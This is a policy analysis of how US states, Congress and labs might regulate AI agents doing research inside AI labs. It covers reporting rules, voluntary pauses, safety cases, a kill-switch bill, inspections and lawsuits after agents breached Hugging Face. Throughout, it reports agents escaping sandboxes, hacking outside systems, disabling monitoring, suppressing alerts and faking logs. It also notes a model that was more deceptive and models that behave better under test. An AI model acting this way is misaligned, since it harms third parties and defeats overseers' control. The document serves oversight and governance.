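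The federal bill would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights, but they could use this power only if they knew that a model existed and who had it. SB 53 gives officials less information, because its quarterly reports contain summaries rather than the underlying test results. The law also provides no independent way to check the reports. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

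These gaps are hard to close without creating other problems. A lab that uses a model to write its next training program is both doing research and using a finished tool. Rules that cover all such work could require paperwork for every small experiment, but if they exempt research, a lab can describe almost anything it does as research. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. But officials would depend on the lab's description of what the system does. A limit on the total compute a model uses after training would be easier to check, though it would apply equally to a harmless customer-service model and an automated researcher.

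### Proposals for wider reporting

OpenAI wants a broader law, although it opposed SB 1047. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement closely matches the Hugging Face breach but would not cover agents that interfere only with their own developer's systems. OpenAI separately called for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. In October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress alerts.

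New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same provisions on internal use as SB 53, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and renew the registration every two years. Officials will learn from the register which companies the law covers, but not which models those companies use internally. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

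In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

California may soon go further than both. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from state agencies and a panel of four outside experts. They include a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, reports on more kinds of incident, licensed auditors, and disclosure of how much computing power developers use to automate AI development (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The panel also recommended powers to shut down models and limit the use of AI to design AI. These measures all need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety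 Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026)).

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would require developers to report more kinds of safety incidents, disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to build new models with little human involvement), and let auditors examine it. The bill would override only less strict state AI laws, so California could keep tougher rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may make his support less important, but the president could still veto the bill.

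Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make a model's ability to accelerate AI research a trigger for reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give Washington a closer view of AI's role in that work. The White House is working out its relationship with AI developers through a task force led by Jay Clayton.

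These proposals address two different problems. Incident reports help officials learn about dangerous failures, but they could miss an acceleration in research, because a lab could double its research speed without an incident.

| Rule or proposal | Would it cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face? | Would it show that AI is speeding up research? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No, according to Cal OES | Only if a lab mentions it in a risk summary |
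| OpenAI's proposed amendment | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if the Act covers the model | Not directly |
| California's November recommendations | Probably | Partly, through data on compute |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Probably | Yes, for work that counts as recursive self-improvement |
| AI Incident Reporting Act's research trigger | Only if the model also accelerates research | Yes, if the lab measures it properly |
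| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | No, unless it also covers incidents | Yes, in part |

The definition of recursive self-improvement will strongly affect when a reporting duty begins. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes it as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A lab where agents did 95% of the research and a few people approved the results would not meet that description, so a reporting duty based on it could start only after most of the acceleration had happened. The FRONTIER Act report's looser description, "little human involvement", would apply sooner but leave more room for argument.

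### What labs could report about automation

Anthropic already publishes one possible indicator, an R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work. The increase also shows how much can change between two or three quarterly reports.

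The index has weaknesses as a basis for regulation. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect both the work and the rating. Another lab might define "leading" differently, in which case regulators could not compare its figure with Anthropic's. A company that expects stricter rules above a certain score also has a reason to overstate its staff's involvement.

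The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of speed. Suppose the 26% were a share of researchers' time and Claude did that work instantly. People would still need 74% of the original time for the rest, so research could go at most 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At 90% the limit would be ten times the original speed, and at 95% twenty times, so a small rise near the top can increase speed more than the whole rise from zero to 26%. Real speed-ups could be smaller, because people have to check the results and experiments have to wait for chips, or larger, if AI systems do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

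The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure, but it is an even weaker indicator of AI's contribution to research, because routine code is long and an important research idea may need only a few lines. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

California's panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they spend on automated research. That figure is harder to inflate or hide, but it too needs a careful definition. If a lab's research agents use 2% of its compute to read, plan and write code, and the experiments they start use another 40%, the lab could accurately report either 2% or 42%.

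No single number would be enough. A useful report would probably combine the following:

- the compute that research agents use, with the experiments they start counted separately
- the share of research tasks that agents finish without a person stepping in
- the time the lab takes to reach a fixed gain in capability or efficiency
- the gap in capability between its best internal model and its best public one
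- the number of times agents escaped their limits or interfered with monitoring.

The third item comes closest to measuring acceleration. If the time keeps shrinking while compute and staff stay about the same, software is probably driving the change. The fourth item would show whether a lab is reserving its most capable systems for internal use.

### How auditors could check the figures

An auditor could test an index like Anthropic's by drawing a random sample of research tasks and asking human experts to rate them without seeing the company's scores. About 300 tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor has to choose the sample, and the record of tasks it comes from has to be complete. The ratings would still involve judgement, so two experts should rate some of the same tasks to show how often they disagree.

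Compute is easier to audit. The auditor can multiply the number of chips a lab owns or rents by the hours they ran, then compare the total with the chip-hours the lab reports for training, experiments, research agents and customers. Invoices and power bills provide a check from outside the company. If 15% of the chip-hours do not appear in any category, the auditor can ask the lab how it used them.

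Sampling is much less useful for rare events. If an auditor inspects 1,000 randomly chosen agent sessions and finds no escape attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 attempts in a million sessions. Auditors would also have to test the lab's automated monitoring, for example by planting fake incidents and counting how many it catches. Since the agents in the July breach faked parts of their logs, the lab should also keep its records where its agents cannot change them.

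Auditors need independence as well as access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs so that the labs keep working with them. When a company decides what outsiders can examine, auditors may accept limits, as METR and Redwood did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

California has begun to build an auditing system. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. Under the November recommendations, the state could revoke auditors' licences and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Auditors would also have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If the state assigned auditors, they would have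 less reason to fear losing customers by being strict. But good auditors would be hard to recruit and keep.

### How enforceable is a duty to report?

Reporting rules cover only a few companies, which makes them easier to administer than controls on thousands of researchers or accounts. But outsiders can see almost nothing of how labs use AI internally. If a lab hides something, officials may find out only from an auditor, an employee or a victim. They cannot easily check the lab's report against independent evidence, whereas export officials can compare a company's sales records with the chips in a data centre.

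SB 53's penalties do little to make up for this. If the state discovered one hidden incident in ten and always imposed the maximum fine, hiding an incident would cost a lab $100,000 on average, while reporting it could cost far more. The state's case against OpenAI now includes the company's own account of more than 80 losses of control, and OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. Labs that look less carefully for incidents, or keep quiet about them, may avoid such suits.

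Fines scaled to revenue, an option Kwon and Casper list, would make failing to report more expensive. Lawmakers could also limit the use in court of reports that labs make quickly and honestly. US aviation regulators similarly waive some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. But a lab might escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it quickly, so any protection would need exceptions.

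Labs may also be able to move some of the work. A company could keep an unreleased model out of New York or the EU until it was ready to sell it, though leaving California would be harder for labs with most of their staff there. Confidential reports also create a security risk, because an office that holds details of several labs' best internal systems is an attractive target for foreign spies. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access to the reports, but more detailed reports would need much better protection.

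Reporting slows research very little, because only a few employees have to collect the figures and deal with auditors. It can still influence a lab's decisions if managers know that officials will see the results. But if a quarterly summary showed that a lab's agents were speeding up its research tenfold, SB 53 would give Cal OES no power to make the lab stop using them.

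## Approval before AI agents do research inside labs: the 2026 pauses and proposals

No US law requires a lab to get permission before it uses AI agents for its own research. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some of this work after their models broke into outside systems during tests. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Several proposals would give outsiders a say in such decisions, but few clearly cover research inside a lab.

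### What the labs stopped

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August.

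The September pause was broader and followed an incident on 20 September, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes. An agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from a few clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

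OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so the company could no longer use those models as agents that write code and run experiments. This is the closest known case to a lab withdrawing permission for automated research, though the pause did not cover less capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that internal inference resumed the same day as training. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, so the pause was probably useful.

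| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters | Varied, with some work still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability and higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
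| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |

Outsiders could check very little of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks into training, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

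In September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions. That decision did not slow research in the same way. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, and the September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why voluntary pauses are fragile

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers even models that the company never releases. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place during development. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. But OpenAI can change these rules itself.

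Anthropic did this with its own policy in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense for a company that fears handing the lead to a less careful rival. But if every lab adopted it, none would pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to take risks.

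Labs might pause more readily if their competitors did too. After OpenAI's September pause, the newsletter writer thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. He also noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

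In October, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to publish proposals for "pacing the frontier". An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes what appear to be those proposals. Labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has left open where the threshold lies and what counts as passing.

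### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers in aviation and nuclear power already write them (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan 2026) adds that the argument has to be defensible, meaning that somebody else should be able to challenge it. A regulator who required a safety case could refuse permission because the argument was weak, without having to prove that the system was dangerous.

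On 28 September OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

OpenAI's September incident illustrates the difficulty. The company's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring produced an alert, but the agent's run continued for hours, so the safety case also needed evidence about how quickly staff would respond. An outside reviewer might have spotted that omission, but the DNS gap would have been much harder to find by reading the safety case.

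The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A lab could therefore present a good case for training a model, then use 10,000 copies of it to work on its successor without writing a second case for that use.

OpenAI's internal procedure, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), goes further. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move from one stage to the next. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adds that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. But OpenAI defines internal deployment as employees using a model for practical work, while the research stage includes using models in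 sandboxes. Agents that run experiments in a sandbox might therefore count as research and never undergo the review required before internal deployment.

### A federal power to shut systems down

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give a government official the final decision, but only after something had gone wrong. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

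The secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its actions from monitors, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first order the company to disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections.

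The bill would miss most automated research because it covers commercial products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train and its operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. A model used only inside a lab earns no such revenue. If officials counted revenue separately for each model, even a public model would be exempt until the year after it earned that much. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

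A company covered by the bill could face penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, the penalties would equal the $500 million in revenue needed to meet the bill's revenue test in 25 days. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, but Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January and could reintroduce it in the new Congress.

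Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to be safer. His point about speed is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes, but weaker for the September incident, in which a clear duty to stop might have saved two hours.

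### Evaluators, the White House accord and conditional limits

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI labs. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a lab could see experiments that never appear in a quarterly summary. But the commitments are voluntary, and evaluators who cannot stop a run can only advise or complain.

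Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may help an auditor get access, but a company that ignores the auditor's advice faces only embarrassment.

IFP has a more conditional proposal, prompted by a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated research. Officials would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a lab crossed that threshold, officials would give it incentives to move staff and compute into safety research, protection against misuse, or products for the public. IFP points out that AI could still improve much faster than today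 under such limits. Chan and colleagues agree that governments need to prepare such measures in advance, because progress during a rapid acceleration would outpace normal policymaking.

| Design | What triggers a decision | Who decides | Does it reach research inside a lab? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | A frontier reinforcement-learning run | The lab, unless a law adds an outside reviewer | Training yes, later use no | None yet |
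| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | The secretary of Homeland Security | Only for systems that also meet the commercial tests | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Embedded evaluators | Anything they notice | The lab, unless it gives them a veto | Yes, if their access extends that far | None |
| White House accord | Mainly the companies' own controls | The companies, with auditors' advice | Unclear | None |
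| IFP's conditional limits | Automated research above a set threshold | Not settled | Yes | Incentives, with details not settled |

Lehane wants mandatory national rules, including shared standards for when labs should slow or stop development. His proposal goes further than any of the voluntary schemes in the table, but he does not say who would order a lab to slow or stop.

### An application to run 10,000 research agents

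None of these designs includes a full procedure for approving research agents. Suppose that Congress creates one, and a lab asks a regulator for permission to run 10,000 agents for a year. They will write code, start experiments and suggest changes to the lab's next model. A useful application would include:

- the exact version of the model and its results on tests for deception and for exceeding instructions
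- the systems the agents can reach, and the compute they can use without a person's approval
- the results of attempts by the lab's strongest models to escape from the sandbox
- the error rates of the monitoring system and the number of staff who answer its alerts
- the method for stopping every agent, and the time it takes.

The regulator could verify some of these claims directly. To confirm which model the agents use, an inspector could compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the weights changes the hash. The inspector would also need to check that the agents were running from the hashed file.

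A surprise drill would test the shutdown procedure. If stopping the agents took two and a half hours, 10,000 of them would do 25,000 hours of work in the meantime, or about 3,100 eight-hour days. OpenAI's August rules are stricter on paper, because the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

Simple arithmetic can also reveal a weak monitoring plan. If 10,000 agents work around the clock in eight-hour sessions, they complete 30,000 sessions a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one session in 1,000 gives staff 30 false alarms a day, which take 15 hours to investigate at half an hour each. If it wrongly flags one in 100, staff need 150 hours a day, or about 19 people on eight-hour shifts. A lab with five reviewers could not keep up and might be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Monitoring also uses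 extra compute, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of the inference it monitors, so this lab would need roughly the capacity of another 2,000 agents.

The regulator would have more trouble judging the sandbox and the model's behaviour. A failed escape attempt does not prove that escape is impossible, and OpenAI's agents found new ways out in September after two months of work on its defences. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI suggests that labs measure how often this happens and block a run if it happens too often, but somebody still has to set the limit.

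### Licensing a model that changes every week

The lab in this example updates its model weekly. If the regulator takes 90 days to review the application, the lab will have built about 13 newer versions by then. It could run the old version, which would slow its research, or run the new one without approval. Requiring a review for every update would mean 52 reviews a year for one group of agents.

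The regulator could instead approve a range of models and require a new application only for large changes. The effect of this rule would depend heavily on which earlier version each new one is compared with. Suppose each weekly update makes the agents 2% better at research. If the lab had to apply only when a version was more than 10% better than the previous one, it would never have to apply, although the agents would be 2.8 times as good after a year. If the regulator compared each version with the one it had approved, the lab would have to apply again after five weeks.

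Some changes should need approval whatever the model's score, such as giving it access to the live internet or permission to edit the next model's training code. The regulator would also need a measure of research ability that the lab could not easily manipulate, which is still an unsolved problem.

US nuclear regulation already has a rule of this kind. Plant operators can make many changes without prior approval if they record why each change does not increase the risk of an accident by more than a minimal amount. Inspectors can examine the records. An AI lab could do the same for its weekly updates, but engineers understand a replacement pump much better than a retrained model. The regulator would therefore have to require approval at a lower level of added risk and inspect more often.

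### Inspectors who work on site

Inspections matter because unapproved agents are almost impossible to detect from outside, whether by counting chips or checking power bills. By Chan and colleagues' figures, 10,000 agents working around the clock would generate about 1.5 × 10^10 tokens a day, only 0.15% of what OpenAI's hardware could produce. The experiments those agents start might use far more compute, but they would look much like experiments started by people.

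The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They work there full time, can visit most areas without notice and watch the operators' daily work. The commission moves them after several years so they do not become too close to the staff.

Access does not guarantee that a regulator will act. In late 2001 the commission's staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but then let it run until February 2002. Weeks later, workers found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision to wait.

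Bank supervision is probably a closer model for AI, because a bank's risks can change every day. At the largest US banks, examiners work on site for much of the year. They read internal records, tell managers to fix problems and can issue formal orders. Most of their findings are confidential, which protects commercial secrets but makes it harder for the public to notice weak supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

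Both failures suggest that AI inspectors would need deadlines with automatic consequences. For example, a lab's permission to run agents could lapse if it had not fixed a serious monitoring flaw within two weeks. The lab would have to ask for more time, and an official would have to approve the request in a signed decision. That would make it harder to leave a warning unanswered.

The number of inspectors is manageable, since ten at each of six labs would be 60 people, while a lab must watch thousands of accounts to stop distillation. Recruiting inspectors would be harder, as it is with auditors. They would also learn valuable algorithmic secrets, so they would need strict security and limits on taking jobs at competing labs.

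An approval rule has an advantage over criminal law or fines after an incident because the authorities can refuse permission before the agents start. But this advantage disappears if a lab can run the agents secretly or describe them as something else.

### When does a tool become a researcher?

Approval rules, like reporting rules, must distinguish a coding tool from an automated researcher, because requiring a licence for every line of code an AI system suggests would be absurd.

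Officials could base the rule on what a system can do without a person's approval. It would then cover an agent that chooses an experiment, starts it on 1,000 chips and uses the results to plan the next one, but not a tool whose suggestions a programmer accepts or rejects one at a time. The rule could exempt systems below a compute limit, counting all of a company's agents together so that a lab could not avoid it by dividing 10,000 agents into 20 projects.

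Even then, a system can cross the line without any change in how people use it. In July, OpenAI described a model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. This happened in an internal evaluation where the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model. An engineer could give the old and new models the same instructions, and the new one could act much more independently. The rule would therefore have to cover the model's behaviour as well as its assigned role, and some cases would remain arguable.

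### Capture and favouritism

A regulator who can stop a lab's research can also help its competitors. After the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, many people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, and a power to approve research would create more opportunities to single out a lab. Large labs might also support complicated rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. Lehane recognises this danger and wants the rules to cover only the few well-funded labs at the frontier, but his employer is one of those labs and would help to shape the rules.

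Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make favouritism easier to challenge. Congress could also give the decision to a bipartisan commission instead of one cabinet secretary. These protections would slow decisions, and a court could not easily judge a case that depended on secret test results. But if the decision stays with the labs, the people who approve a risky run work for the company that profits from it.

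### Delays to safety research

Safety researchers use the same models, chips and agents as everyone else. OpenAI's summer restrictions affected their work too, because the company had to move each kind of research to more secure systems before that research could resume. It moved safety and alignment work first.

A regulator could likewise give safety projects a faster review. Labs would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research, and many projects really are both. The faster review should therefore depend on what the agents can access, not on the project's stated purpose. Agents that study a small, fixed model in an isolated system need less scrutiny than agents that edit the training code of the next frontier model.

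IFP's proposal would reduce the loss by moving resources from restricted work to safety research. A lab could not use all of them productively there, because some staff have the wrong skills and some safety problems appear only in more capable models. But for a short pause, the harm to safety research is probably small compared with the risk of letting agents work in an environment they can escape.

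### Moving research abroad

If approval rules slowed American labs, foreign labs could catch up. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, total about a tenth of the eight-month lead over China that IFP estimates the US has. The real loss was smaller because much of the work continued. A licensing system that stopped all frontier research for 90 days a year would erase more than a third of that lead.

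An American lab could try to avoid the approval requirement by running its agents in another country. It would still need chips there, and the November rule on remote access shows that the US is willing to attach conditions to chips in foreign data centres. Congress could apply the requirement to any company with its headquarters or a large business in the US. Moving the headquarters, researchers and customers would be much harder than renting another data centre, though a new company could start abroad with a few well-known scientists.

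None of this would bind a Chinese lab. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop common guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. Even a domestic inspector would struggle to find 10,000 agents in a large data centre, so verification between rivals would probably require both governments to accept inspectors or monitoring equipment inside their most sensitive sites.

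## Tort liability: who could sue over the Hugging Face breach

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them. Unlike an approval rule, it usually applies after the harm, but a lab that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful beforehand. Tort law also needs no new agency. The July breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, is a useful case for judging how far such claims could go.

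Hugging Face has not sued, and no settlement with OpenAI is publicly known. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of compute. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in July. Delangue later described "good conversations" with OpenAI. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took him to be hinting that his company was too small to fight a frontier lab in court.

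### A negligence claim, step by step

If Hugging Face did sue, it would probably start with negligence. It would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, so Hugging Face would not need a contract with OpenAI to show that it was owed a duty. Courts sometimes limit this duty when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it would have difficulty arguing that a breach was unforeseeable.

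To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points to OpenAI's deliberate choice to switch off safety filters and run the models in an environment that did not contain them. Judges sometimes treat leaving out a precaution as negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the harm, L (B < P × L). As an invented example, suppose closing the test environment's one link to the outside would have cost $200,000, and leaving it open created a 5% chance of $10 million in harm. The expected harm would be $500,000, so OpenAI should have closed the link. OpenAI could reply that it reasonably relied on the sandbox, which failed because of a flaw nobody knew about.

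A California law in force since January 2026 largely prevents OpenAI from contesting causation on the grounds that its models acted in ways no employee chose. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars a company that developed or used an AI system from claiming in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that would be difficult if it had missed earlier warnings, such as its agents' attack on the RubyGems software repository in May.

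Damage may be the hardest element to prove. According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to relate to hacking tests. Hugging Face's main loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. If 50 engineers spent 20 days on this work at $1,000 a day each, the cost would be $1 million, far below the $100 million that Delangue requested.

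Courts often refuse compensation in negligence cases for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. In 2019 California's supreme court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents attacked its own computers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court held that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer or impair how it works. Hugging Face would therefore want evidence that the agents altered or disrupted its systems.

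### Computer-misuse law and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act largely solves the problem of damage, because it lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year and counts the cost of responding to an intrusion toward that amount. Hugging Face would have until about July 2028 to bring a claim. But the Act requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended to hack Hugging Face.

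Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible way around this. One clause applies when somebody "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a model built to exploit software flaws, with its safeguards off and with internet access, could count as reckless. I think this overstates the clause's reach, because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

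The closest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that spread through thousands of computers and disabled many of them. He had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, since Morris's program "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". Unlike Morris, however, OpenAI apparently meant its models to attack only test targets, which limits the precedent.

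Intent would be easier to prove after another breach. A company that knows its agents escape and keeps running them the same way may be wilfully blind, which courts often treat as knowledge. The government also has a policy reason to bring a case, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Legislators could close the gap by creating a new offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. The Act it discusses dates from 1990, long before autonomous agents were a concern.

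### The suits that followed

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first known suit over the breach on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-misuse law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" causes unauthorised access, and claims that OpenAI's staff acted with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

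LASST, which was not itself hacked, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. It claims standing because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The state's supreme court accepted a similar basis for standing in 2023. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under this law, so LASST is seeking a court order against unauthorised access by OpenAI and its agents. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

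The state's suit of 16 November is easier to bring because the Attorney General does not need to show a loss of his own. It alleges a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

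California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it named two OpenAI entities. The total depends on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the July attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each misleading statement a member of the public received | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

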